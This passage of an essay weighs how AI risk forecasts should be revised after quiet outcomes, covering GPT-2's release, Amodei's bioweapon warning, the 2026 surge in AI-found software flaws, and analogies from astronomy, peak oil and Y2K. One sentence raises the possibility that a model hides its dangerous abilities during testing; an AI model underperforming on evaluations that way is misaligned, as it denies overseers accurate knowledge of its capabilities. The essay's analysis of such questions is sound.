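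Both sides have used the episode in their arguments. At the time, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to generate. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a paper on ways of releasing models, notes that the staged release was controversial but that some people still recommend the method. To show how the method can fail, it cites Stability AI, which in 2022 first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, only for the model's weights to leak 12 days later. Sceptics still cite GPT-2 as the harmless model that its makers thought too dangerous to release, and as a reason to discount newer warnings.

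The sceptics have a point about GPT-2 itself. People who expected the first fluent text generator to fill the internet with lies should have concluded that a shortage of fluent text was not holding propagandists back, or at least that GPT-2's text was not good enough to help them much. They should also have become a little less confident in their ability to tell which model would be dangerous.

But OpenAI also wrote in November 2019 that misuse would become more likely as models became more reliable and coherent. Fraud and fabricated information involving AI are now common, so that part of the warning has held up well. The episode is therefore a reason for sceptics to lower their estimate of how dangerous GPT-2 was, but not to dismiss the concern that better models would be misused more. It has very little bearing on extinction, because OpenAI was worried about spam and fake news.

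### Biological attacks

Dario Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement. Four years later, as head of Anthropic, he gave the US Senate a much graver warning, about biological weapons. The wording of that warning matters because people have since repeated it in several versions.

Some steps in making biological weapons require expertise that people cannot get from Google or textbooks. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) reported that the AI systems of the time could supply some of this expertise, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a "substantial risk" that AI would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces", but only "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". AI with that ability could greatly increase the number of people able to carry out a large-scale attack.

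This is a conditional claim about the first link. Amodei did not predict that anyone would attack. The condition is missing from the spoken remarks quoted in Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, which refer to AI "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported the warning as a fear that people could use AI to create bioweapons "in as little as two years". A reader who saw only the news story could easily remember it as a prediction of an attack by July 2025.

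The written version's window ran from July 2025 to July 2026. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical background make weapons of this kind. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

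These decisions are modest evidence that Amodei was right about the capability. A company may be unable to rule out a danger because the danger is real, or because its tests are poor. Suppose a company would be unable to rule it out 90% of the time if its model had the capability and 50% of the time if it did not. The likelihood ratio is then 1.8, which would raise the estimated probability of the capability from 50% to 64%. The two companies' decisions are not independent evidence, since the companies use similar tests and have similar reasons to be careful. Anthropic was also, in effect, evaluating a warning from its own chief executive.

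By late 2026, there was no publicly known large-scale biological attack in which AI had helped. This is weak evidence about what AI can do, because such attacks were already extremely rare. If the chance of one was 1% a year before AI, we can compare the view that AI has left it there with the view that AI has raised it to 10%. Over the year and a half or so since mid-2025, the chance of seeing no attack would be 98.5% on the first view and 85% on the second. The likelihood ratio is 0.87, so someone who thought the two views equally likely should now give the second a probability of 46%. If AI had only tripled the danger, the ratio would be 0.97.

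How much people who were worried should revise their views therefore depends on which version of the warning they believed. Someone who took it as a forecast and thought an attack by mid-2026 was as likely as not should roughly halve the odds on the theory that led them to expect one. They probably overestimated how many people both want to carry out such an attack and are competent enough to try. Someone who believed only the written version has much less to revise. But they can't count the warning as a success either, because it predicted what would happen without safeguards, and the companies adopted them. Whether those safeguards explain the absence of an attack is a separate question. People who were worried also need to say what performance, on what test, would count as filling in all the missing pieces. Amodei described Anthropic's study only "at a very coarse level of detail", for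 understandable reasons, so outsiders couldn't check it.

A sceptic who predicted in 2023 that there would be no attack was right, but so was nearly everyone who considered how rare attacks are. Sceptics who argued that chatbots could only repeat what anybody can look up, however, should have become somewhat less sure when two leading companies tested their own models and could not confirm this. Both sides would learn more from a laboratory trial with novices than from several more years without an attack.

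### Software flaws

In his testimony, Amodei also named cybersecurity as a field in which people might misuse AI on a large scale. Hackers attack computers every day, so the third link is practically certain. If AI gave attackers a big advantage, the effects should show up quickly.

In 2026 AI became very good at finding flaws in software. By mid-November, the security firm VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 newly recorded flaws, more than twice the total for 2025 (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*). VulnCheck believes that researchers found most of them with the help of AI. Forecasters had thought so many possible but unlikely. Early in the year, one told Computer Weekly to expect about 60,000, with a 10% chance of more than 118,000.

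The capability has clearly arrived, and the internet still works. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites VulnCheck's finding that the share of flaws attackers have exploited is stable at about 1.4%. Even with a stable share, the number of exploited flaws doubles when the total doubles. At 1.4%, attackers would have exploited about 670 of the 48,150 flaws recorded in 2025, and would exploit 1,400 out of 100,000.

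The share has been steady only within 2026. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) gives 1.9% for the first half of 2025 and 1.4% for the first half of 2026, when 495 flaws had their first confirmed exploitation. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) counts 884 for all of 2025, an average of 442 per half-year. The number of exploited flaws therefore rose, but it did not double.

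Other counts, which use stricter or narrower definitions, show larger increases. Greig's *Google* (2026) reports that Google's researchers counted 141 flaws that became public and came under attack in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) found that the US government's list of exploited flaws had grown by 324 entries by late November, compared with 224 for 2025. The table's growth figures for VulnCheck, Google and all recorded flaws use partial 2026 counts scaled up to a full year.

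| What the count covers | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recorded flaws (Cornelißen) | 48,150 | 97,664 by 14 November | About 130% |
| Flaws with first evidence of exploitation (VulnCheck) | 884 | 495 in six months | 12% |
| Flaws disclosed and exploited (Google) | 127 | 141 in eight months | 67% |
| Additions to the US government's list (KBY Technologies) | 224 | 324 by 27 November | 45% |

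All three counts of exploited flaws rose, but by much less than the number of recorded flaws did. The exact size of the increase is uncertain. Cornelißen gives another VulnCheck figure, 1,363 exploited flaws for 2026 up to mid-November. If that was counted the same way as the 495 for the first half, the monthly rate has more than doubled since June, but it may be a different kind of count.

The 1.4% is a poor measure of danger. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, keeps the totals for recorded and exploited flaws separate. One reason is that more organisations may now add flaws to the public catalogue, which increases the recorded total without helping attackers. A fall in the exploited share could therefore result from a change in record-keeping.

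We can partly avoid this problem by looking only at flaws that AI helped to find. VulnCheck identified 1,061 of these in the first half of 2026, and attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. So there is no sign that the flaws AI finds are especially useful or useless to attackers. With only 14 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

Exploitation grew much more slowly than discovery. Dontje (2026), in *There's only so much code*, written for Cisco's security group Talos, argues that this is because AI is working through decades of old code and most of the flaws it finds are never used in attacks. Of the 975 flaws that Microsoft announced in September, attackers had exploited three. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports Talos's further argument that attackers need only enough working flaws to reach their targets,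 so they gain little from extra ones and keep reusing those they have. More than a third of the flaws under active attack date from 2025 or earlier.

This is a good explanation, but it also shows that the counts measure only how many different flaws attackers use. One widespread flaw can do more damage than hundreds of obscure ones, and attackers could double the number of break-ins without using a new flaw. The lists also lag, because a flaw is added only when somebody finds evidence of an attack. Many of the flaws announced this autumn have not had time to appear, so the share for 2026 will probably rise a little.

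The clearest change for the worse is in how soon flaws are exploited after they are published. The median time fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). Part of this drop may come from a surge in new flaws, which makes the typical exploited flaw younger even if attackers are no quicker. The number exploited within 31 days of publication held steady at about 200. But Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study security updates to work out which flaws they fix, which is easier than finding unknown flaws.

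Greig describes an example of this. An AI agent built by Hacktron AI, working without human direction, found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's software. Within four days of the flaw's disclosure, Google saw a group of attackers exploiting it, and five more groups had joined in within a week. The people who found the flaw meant to make the software safer, and they did for anyone who installed the update in time, but everyone else was worse off for a while. The second link held, though not quite in the way people had feared, because the attackers only needed to read the announcement and didn't need access to the AI that found the flaw.

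People who expected attacks to increase in step with the number of flaws should lower that expectation. They assumed that attackers were short of flaws to exploit, which was evidently wrong. They have better grounds for worrying about the time between a flaw's announcement and its repair, and should shift some of their concern to that. Sceptics should stop citing the 1.4% as proof that nothing happened, since every count of exploited flaws has risen. They can fairly say that the increase has been far smaller than the increase in discoveries, and that it is nowhere near a catastrophe.

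Talos also expects discoveries to peak and then decline, as AI runs out of flaws to find in old code and developers use it to check new code before release. It compares this to format string flaws, which researchers first recognised in 2000, found in growing numbers until 2005 and then found less and less. Talos has not given a date for the peak this time, so almost any number of discoveries in 2027, including a further doubling, would be compatible with its view.

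## Judging an assumption added to save a failed prediction

Talos's theory is that discoveries of software flaws will peak and then decline. If they double again in 2027, Talos can say that there was more old code to search than anyone had thought. That might well be true, but the theory would have survived only because of an assumption added afterwards. People on both sides of the AI debate often add such assumptions, and some of these additions are good science.

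### Neptune and Vulcan

Few theories predict anything by themselves. To predict where Uranus will be next month, we have to add to Newton's laws the masses and positions of the sun and the other planets, and some assumptions about telescopes. Philosophers call these additions auxiliary assumptions. If the prediction fails, we know that the theory or at least one auxiliary assumption is wrong, but we don't know which. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) quotes the physicist Pierre Duhem making this point about laboratory work: "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed".

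Astronomers faced this problem in the 1840s, when Uranus was straying from its predicted path. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams dropped the assumption that there were no more planets rather than reject Newton's theory of gravity, and each calculated where an unseen planet must be. In 1846 observers found Neptune within about a degree of Le Verrier's predicted position.

Le Verrier tried the same thing with Mercury. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the sun moves slightly faster than Newton's theory allows, so Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing it, and Le Verrier died convinced that it existed. But there was no such planet. This time the fault was in Newton's theory, and Einstein's general relativity later accounted for Mercury's motion without an extra planet.

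When Le Verrier proposed Vulcan, nobody could have known that it, unlike Neptune, would turn out not to exist. He had used the same method for both, and in both cases observers knew roughly where to look. After Neptune, a sensible astronomer would have given Vulcan good odds. An assumption added to save a theory can therefore be respectable and still be false. The reported sightings of Vulcan also suggest that people who hope to confirm such an assumption may see what they are looking for.

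### Popper's test and Lakatos's

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that scientists may save a theory by changing an auxiliary assumption if the change leads to new predictions that could turn out false. His own example is the discovery of Neptune, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. His example of the opposite is Marxism, which had predicted that capitalism would destroy itself and that revolution would come first in the most developed economies. When neither happened, Marxists could blame counter-revolutionaries, but they didn't specify which actions had made the difference or what to expect next. An assumption like this is ad hoc, meaning that nothing supports it except the failure it explains and it gives us nothing new to test.

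The Vulcan hypothesis passes Popper's test, since astronomers could look for the planet. Imre Lakatos also asked whether the new predictions came true. *Science as Successful Prediction* (Lakatos, 1970) calls a series of revised theories theoretically progressive if each version predicts some new and unexpected fact, and empirically progressive if some of those predictions succeed. A series that fails on either count is degenerating. The Neptune hypothesis met both conditions, while the Vulcan hypothesis met only the first.

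Lakatos also describes a worse move, a "content-decreasing" reinterpretation, in which defenders remove the contradiction by changing what their words mean. Redefining "powerful AI" after its predicted date has passed is an example.

A prediction has to be surprising to count as new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that a theory gains nothing by predicting what its rivals or common sense already predict. Halley's prediction of when and where a comet would return was impressive because nobody without Newton's theory could have made it. Suppose a worried forecaster explains a quiet year by saying that the dangerous models are still to come, and adds that next year's models will be better. The added prediction is testable, but its success would not support the explanation, because nearly everyone already expects better models.

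Lakatos's criteria have no deadline, for good reason. If the earth goes round the sun, the nearer stars should seem to shift a little against the farther ones over the year. Copernicus published in 1543, but the stars are so far away that the shift is tiny, and astronomers first measured it in 1838. A critic who had allowed him fifty years would have rejected a true theory. Astronomers could wait, but a government deciding whether to restrict AI cannot wait that long. A forecaster who wants to influence such a decision should be able to say what we will see within a few years if the added assumption is right.

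A theory whose revisions pass this test is worth keeping under consideration, but passing doesn't tell us how strongly to believe it. Mayo's *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) notes Lakatos's concession that people can defend any core theory "progressively" by blaming suitable auxiliary assumptions. With enough ingenuity, somebody will find an addition that leads to a successful prediction.

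### Dividing the blame

Probability theory gives an answer to that. Suppose a forecaster is 70% confident in a theory of AI danger and 60% confident in an auxiliary assumption, perhaps that somebody would try to misuse the models within a year. The two are independent. If both are true, harm is certain. Otherwise, a quiet year has a 50% probability. The year then passes without harm.

| Theory | Auxiliary | Before | After a quiet outcome |
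|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 42% | 0% |
| True | False | 28% | 48.3% |
| False | True | 18% | 31.0% |
| False | False | 12% | 20.7% |

The quiet outcome rules out the first row. It was equally likely under the other three, so they keep their proportions and we divide each by their total of 58%. Confidence in the theory falls from 70% to 48%, and confidence in the auxiliary from 60% to 31%. The auxiliary's drop is larger because it was less probable to begin with.

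Gershman gives a general formula for this, which comes from the philosopher Michael Strevens. If T is the starting credence in the theory and A is the probability of the auxiliary given the theory, then:

new credence in the theory = T × (1 − A) / (1 − A × T)

Here that is 0.7 × 0.4 / 0.58, or 48%. The 50% cancels out, and any other figure would have given the same answer as long as it was the same in all three remaining rows. That is a big assumption, and *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling 1982) shows how much the answer depends on it.

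Dorling's case is another puzzle from astronomy. Old records suggested that the moon was gradually speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace seemed to have explained this with Newton's theory, until Adams found a mistake in the calculation. The observations now contradicted the theory if one assumed that nothing, such as friction from the tides, was slowing the earth's rotation enough to matter. Dorling guessed that a typical astronomer of the time was 90% sure of Newton's theory and 60% sure of the assumption about the earth. Rival theories explained the moon's acceleration no better, and Dorling estimated that only 2% of the probability astronomers gave to them belonged to ones that could have explained it.

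On these figures, confidence in Newton's theory falls from 90% to 89.7%, and confidence in the auxiliary falls from 60% to about 0.3%. When Dorling instead makes the theory the less probable of the two, starting it at 60% and the auxiliary at 90%, the theory still falls only to 56%, while the auxiliary falls to 6.7%. The theory loses little in both cases because its rivals predicted the observation about as poorly.

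Karl Marx predicted that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism, but they rose. Nearly every rival theory had predicted a rise, so Dorling concludes that the failed prediction severely damaged the credibility of Marx's theory, whatever its defenders said about auxiliary assumptions.

In this respect, the AI risk argument is more like Marx's theory than Newton's, because people who think advanced AI is not dangerous expect every milestone to pass quietly. If we change the example so that a quiet outcome is certain when the theory is false, and still 50% likely when the theory is true but the auxiliary is false, the theory's probability falls to 32% (0.14 divided by 0.44). A worried person may object that if nobody tried to misuse the models, a quiet year was certain under their theory too. If so, the probability goes back up to 48%. The two sides should therefore argue about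 how likely a quiet outcome was if the theory is true and only the auxiliary failed. Sceptics are in the same position when AI does something they said it could not do, because people who expected rapid progress will not have been surprised.

The formula also shows why someone who made a bold prediction can't consistently defend the theory afterwards by saying the auxiliary was always doubtful. Suppose harm follows only if both the theory and the auxiliary are true. Someone who gave harm a 90% chance must have been at least 90% sure of each. If they were 95% sure of each, a quiet outcome should cut their confidence in the theory to 49%. Someone who was 95% sure of the theory but only 30% sure of the auxiliary should drop only to 93%, but they should have given harm a 28.5% chance from the start.

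The Bayesian account treats an ad hoc assumption like any other. Gershman describes it as one that had a low probability beforehand but fits the evidence very well. The good fit counts in its favour, but only in proportion to how probable it was before. In the table, the 28% covers every way the theory could be true and the auxiliary false. A particular explanation, such as the police secretly stopping every attacker, accounts for only a small share of that.

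Gershman argues more broadly that people who keep a belief despite evidence against it aren't necessarily irrational. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, one supporting each side, and each group became more convinced of its existing view. That could be rational if they suspected researchers of bias. Similarly, someone who already believes AI companies conceal incidents could treat an uneventful year as a sign of concealment.

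The philosopher Mandelbaum doubts that minds work this way. He argues that we change our beliefs in ways that protect us, as if we had a "psychological immune system". Gershman calls it an open question whether people are rational in the way the model describes. A person with unusual but honest starting beliefs can look exactly like one who invents excuses. We can tell them apart only if, before the result came in, they wrote down how much they trusted the auxiliary.

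### Peak oil

Oil forecasters revised their theory repeatedly over several decades, and we can now see how most of the revisions turned out. In 1956 Marion King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, argued that output from a finite stock of oil starts at zero, rises to a peak and falls back to zero. On a graph of output over time, the area under the curve is the total oil ever extracted. Hubbert could therefore sketch the rest of the curve from an estimate of that total and the output so far. For the United States, a total of 150 billion barrels implied a peak around 1965, and 200 billion implied a peak around 1970. The extra 50 billion barrels delayed the peak by only about five years because output was growing so quickly.

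US oil output peaked in 1970 and then declined for most of the next four decades. Few people in the industry had expected this, so the prediction was a success of the kind Lakatos wanted. It was a little less precise than is often said, because the successful date came from the larger estimated total, which Hubbert thought optimistic, and the actual peak was about 17% higher than the curve. Hubbert also sketched a curve for world output that peaked around 2000, when actual output was still growing.

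Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère revived the method in *Scientific American* in 1998 with new estimates of reserves. They expected world crude oil output to peak around 2004 or 2005 and then decline irreversibly, according to the abstract of *Peak oil, 20 years later* (2019), a paper by the chemist Ugo Bardi. Others predicted more dramatic consequences. IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking* describes an engineer's theory that declining oil would return humanity to living like hunter-gatherers. As with AI, the milestone and the harm were separate predictions, although people often heard them as one.

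Instead, oil output kept growing, apart from a dip of 0.2% in 2007 and a fall of 2.5% in 2009, after the financial crisis. American companies had learned to extract oil from shale by drilling sideways and fracturing the rock. By 2018 US output had passed its 1970 record.

The forecast of a world decline depended on the theory that output from ordinary oil fields would soon peak, and on the auxiliary assumption that nothing else could replace that oil in time. Suppose someone was 80% sure of each. When total output kept growing, the formula would have lowered both to 44%. But anyone could then look up how much oil was coming from shale and see that the auxiliary assumption was false. That alone explains the growth, so confidence in the theory about ordinary fields returns to 80%. We need the formula only when we have no separate evidence about the theory or the assumption.

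So the first revision, that shale had delayed the peak, had excellent independent support. It also led to new predictions. An essay from the Cary Institute, an ecological research centre in New York State, argued that shale had added nothing to the oil in the earth's crust, and predicted a peak "even with new technologies" in about 2020. The author deserves credit for ruling out new technology as an excuse in advance. Output fell in 2020, but because of the pandemic, and by 2023 the world was producing more oil than ever. Like the hypothesis of the planet Vulcan, the revision was reasonable to propose but wrong.

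Some forecasters moved their dates without such a clear reason. *Lessons from the hysteria about peak oil (2005-2013)* (2016) lists predictions made from 2003 to 2008, including Laherrère's new date of 2020. That is a delay of about fifteen years within a decade of the original forecast, though the two dates may not cover the same kinds of oil. In the same list, the big energy agencies expected no peak before 2030, and the economist Michael Lynch expected none at all. These rivals had expected output to keep growing, so its growth should have counted heavily against the peak forecasts, as rising wages did against Marx.

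The best-known retreat is to "conventional oil", which leaves out shale and other sources that are harder to exploit. For many people this was a content-decreasing reinterpretation, but Campbell and Laherrère have a better defence, because their 1998 article was explicitly about conventional oil. They did rather well on that narrow claim, since the International Energy Agency later put the peak of conventional crude in the second half of the 2000s, only a few years after their date. But most readers cared about conventional oil only because they thought a shortage of it would mean a shortage of oil, and that reason for alarm has not survived.

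Bardi, who belonged to an association of peak-oil researchers, has defended the theory in several ways. Resilience's *The fate of new truths* (2012) answered "In a sense, yes" to whether the group had been right. *Peak Oil, 20 Years Later* (2018) conceded that the 1998 forecast had been too pessimistic about the total supply of liquid fuels, but called it a valuable warning that decision-makers had ignored. Bardi still cited Hubbert's success in the United States in the theory's defense. The warning could have been valuable even though the date was wrong, but to show this Bardi would need to say what governments should have done by 2005 and why it would have been worth the cost, given that the shortage did not come.

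Less than three weeks later, Bardi (2018) wrote that experts had expected the world peak around 2010 and that shale had delayed it by a few years. Other forecasters had said 2010, but measuring from then instead of from 2004 makes the miss look smaller. Bardi added that the peak now seemed close and that people would probably not recognise or discuss it when it came. This last addition fails every test. A peak would eventually show up in production figures, but a peak that nobody notices cannot be the crisis the movement warned about.

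The remaining claim is that output of a finite resource must peak some day. This is true, but nobody disputed it, and it doesn't help anyone decide when to act. The peak oil movement had collapsed by then. *Why the Peak Oil Movement Failed* (2017), written by a sympathiser, calls the movement dead for all practical purposes and names its failed predictions as one obvious reason.

### How forecasters excuse themselves

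In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock examined experts' forecasts about events such as the fate of the Soviet Union and whether Quebec would leave Canada. For some of these forecasts, the experts first estimated how likely each outcome was under their own view of the world and under a rival view, so Tetlock could calculate how much each result should change their minds. Experts whose forecasts came true tended to gain confidence in their view, but those whose forecasts failed lost far less confidence than they should have, given their earlier estimates.

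They had plenty of reasons, which Tetlock sorted into a list:

- The conditions for the forecast were never met.
- Something unforeseeable from outside interfered.
- The event almost happened.
- It has not happened yet, but it will.
- Politics is too unpredictable for a single result to mean much.
- It was the right mistake to make, because the opposite error would have been worse.
- Unlikely things sometimes happen.

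Any of these reasons can be true. In 1995 Quebec voted to stay in Canada by about one percentage point, so an expert who had predicted that it would leave really was almost right. But the experts applied the reasons very unevenly. Those who had predicted that Canada would hold together could have said that they were almost wrong, but people seldom say that about a success. This suggests that when an AI milestone passes quietly, we should ask sceptics whether they got lucky, as well as asking worried forecasters whether they were nearly right.

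A more famous study seems to show the stronger result that failure makes believers more enthusiastic. *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a woman near Chicago who believed she received messages from aliens. Martin predicted that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue the faithful. The three psychologists joined the group by posing as believers. They reported that the members had shown little interest in recruiting until the prophecy failed, but then decided that their goodness had averted the flood and eagerly began to spread the news.

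Festinger's papers are evidence against much of this. The University of Michigan unsealed them in early 2025, as Bunk reports, and in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) checked the book against them. The group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due, sending letters to magazines, planning a book and trying to win over high-school students. On December 18, three days before the predicted date, Riecken himself noted "a great deal of proselytizing". After the flood failed to come, according to Kelly, Martin recanted and the group soon dissolved.

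The researchers had also interfered. Members treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. When no saucer came, Riecken told Charles Laughead, a leading member, that he was losing faith and asked for help. Laughead replied that he himself had given up too much to doubt, which Riecken took as confirmation of Festinger's theory. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin wrote the message explaining why there had been no flood only after that announcement.

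The evidence of early recruiting and interference is hard to dismiss because it comes largely from the researchers' own notes. Laughead's speech is more ambiguous. A researcher prompted it, but the words were Laughead's, and they are close to what Festinger expected a committed believer to say. *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (2025) quotes a report in The Debrief that says not everyone thinks Kelly has overturned the older findings. Other scholars have concluded that religious groups often survive a failed prophecy. Kelly answers that surviving groups are easier to find and study than groups that fall apart, and cites four later studies in which failure did not produce a burst of recruiting. In two of these, both about Jehovah's Witnesses, the failed prophecies hurt recruitment.

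Anyone who explains continued worry about AI by comparing it to Martin's group is therefore relying on a study that has lost much of its credibility. Tetlock's findings are a better guide. They suggest that people under-react when their own predictions fail, and they apply to sceptics as much as to people worried about AI.

### Excuses in the AI debate

Besides claiming that precautions prevented the harm, people often make four other excuses when predictions about AI fail. Both sides of the debate use all four.

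"Only the timing was wrong" is on Tetlock's list, and the AI Futures Project used a version of it in December 2025, when it moved its dates later and assumed a smaller speed-up from AI. The revision was good by Popper's standard because it had independent support, including METR's trial of AI coding tools, and implied new probabilities that anyone could check. METR's report on Anthropic then pointed to a speed-up to which the revised model had assigned a very low probability. If the report is right, the new assumption was wrong and the group's original dates were closer to the truth, so the revision made the forecast worse even though it met Popper's standard.

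Sceptics need the same excuse when a capability comes early. Someone who expected that AI would not solve the great unsolved problems of mathematics for decades may say they were wrong only about the date. But they presumably had a reason for the date, such as a belief that language models can only recombine what they have read. If that belief made an early proof very unlikely, the proof counts against the belief too. To keep it, they should specify what AI will still be unable to do in, say, three years.

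The assumption that danger starts above a threshold has led to one modestly successful prediction. In 2019, OpenAI warned that people would misuse better models more than they had misused GPT-2. The prediction was new and came true, but it wasn't very surprising, since many people who thought the alarm over GPT-2 was silly would also have expected criminals to use better tools. Anyone who claims there is a threshold for catastrophe is making a different claim, and still has to say what level of capability they mean.

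Sceptics make a comparable assumption when they accept what AI can do now but expect its abilities to level off soon. If they raise the expected limit after each new model, they are doing what peak-oil forecasters did when they kept postponing the predicted peak.

People defending a risk argument can sometimes truthfully say that a system was not the kind they meant. Grace's version of the argument, written in 2022, is explicitly about goal-directed systems more capable than any human. People who relied on it can say, without adding an assumption, that the chatbots of 2023 did not test it. This defence isn't available to people who warned about misuse, which doesn't require a system with goals of its own. It is also getting weaker, because companies now sell AI that carries out long tasks by itself. It will fail if such systems become clearly superhuman and remain harmless.

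A sceptic may likewise say that they doubted only language models on their own, not those that can run programs and check their own proofs. If they wrote that at the time, their narrow claim may be correct, but it misled anyone who took it to mean that machines would not be proving major theorems soon, just as Campbell and Laherrère's claim about a peak in conventional oil misled readers who took it to mean a shortage. If they did not write it at the time, they are changing the meaning of their words to avoid a failure.

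The claim that "the benchmark did not measure real intelligence" had good independent support in 2025, when AI came much closer to the predictions of *AI 2027* on coding tests than on the speed-up of AI research. Those who said that test scores exaggerated AI's usefulness could point to that gap and predict that it would persist. METR's report suggests that the gap has narrowed a good deal, though Tadepalli's objections leave the matter unsettled. Sceptics who still make this argument should name a piece of real work that AI will fail at, because nobody can check for "real intelligence".

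People worried about AI risk have their own version of this excuse. When a model does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, they may say that the testers didn't try hard enough to bring them out, or that the model hid them. The first explanation is easy to check. Another team can spend more time and money testing the same model, and if it finds no more than the first team did, worried people should accept the original result.

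A theory loses more credibility when each failed prediction needs a new excuse than when one excuse explains them all. Suppose the theory in the earlier table starts at 70% and meets three quiet outcomes. If its defenders blame a different auxiliary assumption each time, and each assumption had a 60% chance of being true, the theory's probability falls to 48%, then 27%, then 13%. If the failure of a single assumption explains all three outcomes, the probability stays at 48% after the first. A forecaster who blames timing one year, the kind of system the next and the benchmark the year after should therefore be much less confident in the theory than one who gave the same explanation throughout.

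## Testing the claim that precautions prevented the harm

When a feared harm doesn't happen, people who took precautions often say their precautions prevented it. They may be right, but a false alarm would look much the same. If a town builds a flood wall and then stays dry for ten years, the wall may have held back several floods, or the river may never have risen. The better a precaution works, the less necessary it seems to have been, which writers on disasters call the preparedness paradox.

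A town that built a flood wall and stayed dry could test whether the wall prevented a flood by looking for a high-water mark on the river side of the wall, or by checking whether the next town, which never built one, flooded.

### Protected and unprotected cases

Suppose a protected system has a 5% chance of failing if some danger to computers is real, and an unprotected one has a 60% chance. If the danger is a false alarm, neither will fail. When a protected system does not fail, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/1, so someone who thought the danger 50% likely to be real should still think it 48.7% likely. When an unprotected system does not fail, the ratio is 0.40/1, and the estimate should fall to 28.6%.

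| Systems that got through quietly | Credence in the danger if all were protected | If all were unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.7% | 28.6% |
| 3 | 46.2% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 37.5% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.6% | Practically zero |

It takes about 18 quiet protected systems to count as much as one quiet unprotected system. But a hundred protected systems should produce about five failures if the danger is real. If nobody can find any, people who credit the precautions have some explaining to do. (The table treats the systems as independent, which overstates the evidence if they share software or suppliers.)

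We can therefore look for four kinds of evidence that precautions worked:

- Similar cases without precautions went worse.
- There was more harm where people did less.
- People found faults beforehand, and tests showed what those faults would have done.
- Things that the precautions missed went wrong.

### The millennium bug

The most disputed case is the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K. From the 1960s on, programmers saved storage space by writing years with two digits. A program that sorts or subtracts such dates treats "00" as earlier than "99" and may read 2000 as 1900. In January 2000, payroll software at Berlin's German Opera treated children born in 1995 as 95 years old and stopped their parents' family subsidy.

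Some people mainly expected errors of this sort. Others feared that chips inside power stations, lifts and aircraft would all fail at midnight and that the failures would spread until society broke down. Precautions might have prevented the errors even if society was never in danger of breaking down, so we need to judge the two fears separately.

Nobody knows how much the world spent preparing for Y2K. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) cites a Commerce Department estimate of about $100 billion for the United States and a journalist's estimate of $500 billion for the world. In an interview published as the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), John Koskinen, who coordinated the White House's response, preferred a world total of $200 billion because he assumed that about half of the spending was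 American. Some of the money bought equipment that organisations would have replaced within a few years anyway.

On January 1, 2000, there were hundreds of small problems but no serious disruption. The Senate committee judged that the effort had been justified, but the Australian economist John Quiggin, who had written sceptical newspaper columns before the date, argued in *The Y2K scare* (2004) that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. The best-informed defence of the repairs came from Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who had led Y2K services internationally for the consultancy Deloitte & Touche. His *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) called the repairs a major success. Both men had reputations at stake, so their evidence should count for more than their verdicts.

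### Faults found before the date

Some of the best evidence that the Y2K repairs prevented harm comes from tests in which people set clocks forward. When Chrysler did this at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system stopped anyone from getting in or out. When a Swedish nuclear utility tried it in 1998, the computers shut down the reactor. These tests showed directly what the faults would have done, although a reactor shutdown is expensive rather than catastrophic.

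A complete count is more useful than the striking examples people remember. Martyn Thomas quotes one from the food company Kraft, which tested 832 industrial controllers. About 83 used dates, and 4% of those had a fault, which makes three faulty controllers, or 0.4% of the total. Kraft had good reason to look for them, because a faulty controller could leave food undercooked. But the count gave no reason to expect most of the factory to stop.

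Testing also removed much of the fear of a general breakdown before January 1, 2000. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2–3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside other machines, would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, according to the Senate committee, the projection was 0.001%. Koskinen put the number of such chips at 30 to 50 billion, so the expected failures fell from at least 600 million to at most 500,000. They fell because engineers discovered that most chips didn't depend on the date, not because they had repaired hundreds of millions of chips in under a year. Y2K was therefore largely a false alarm for the chips themselves, though the computers that controlled them sometimes needed fixing.

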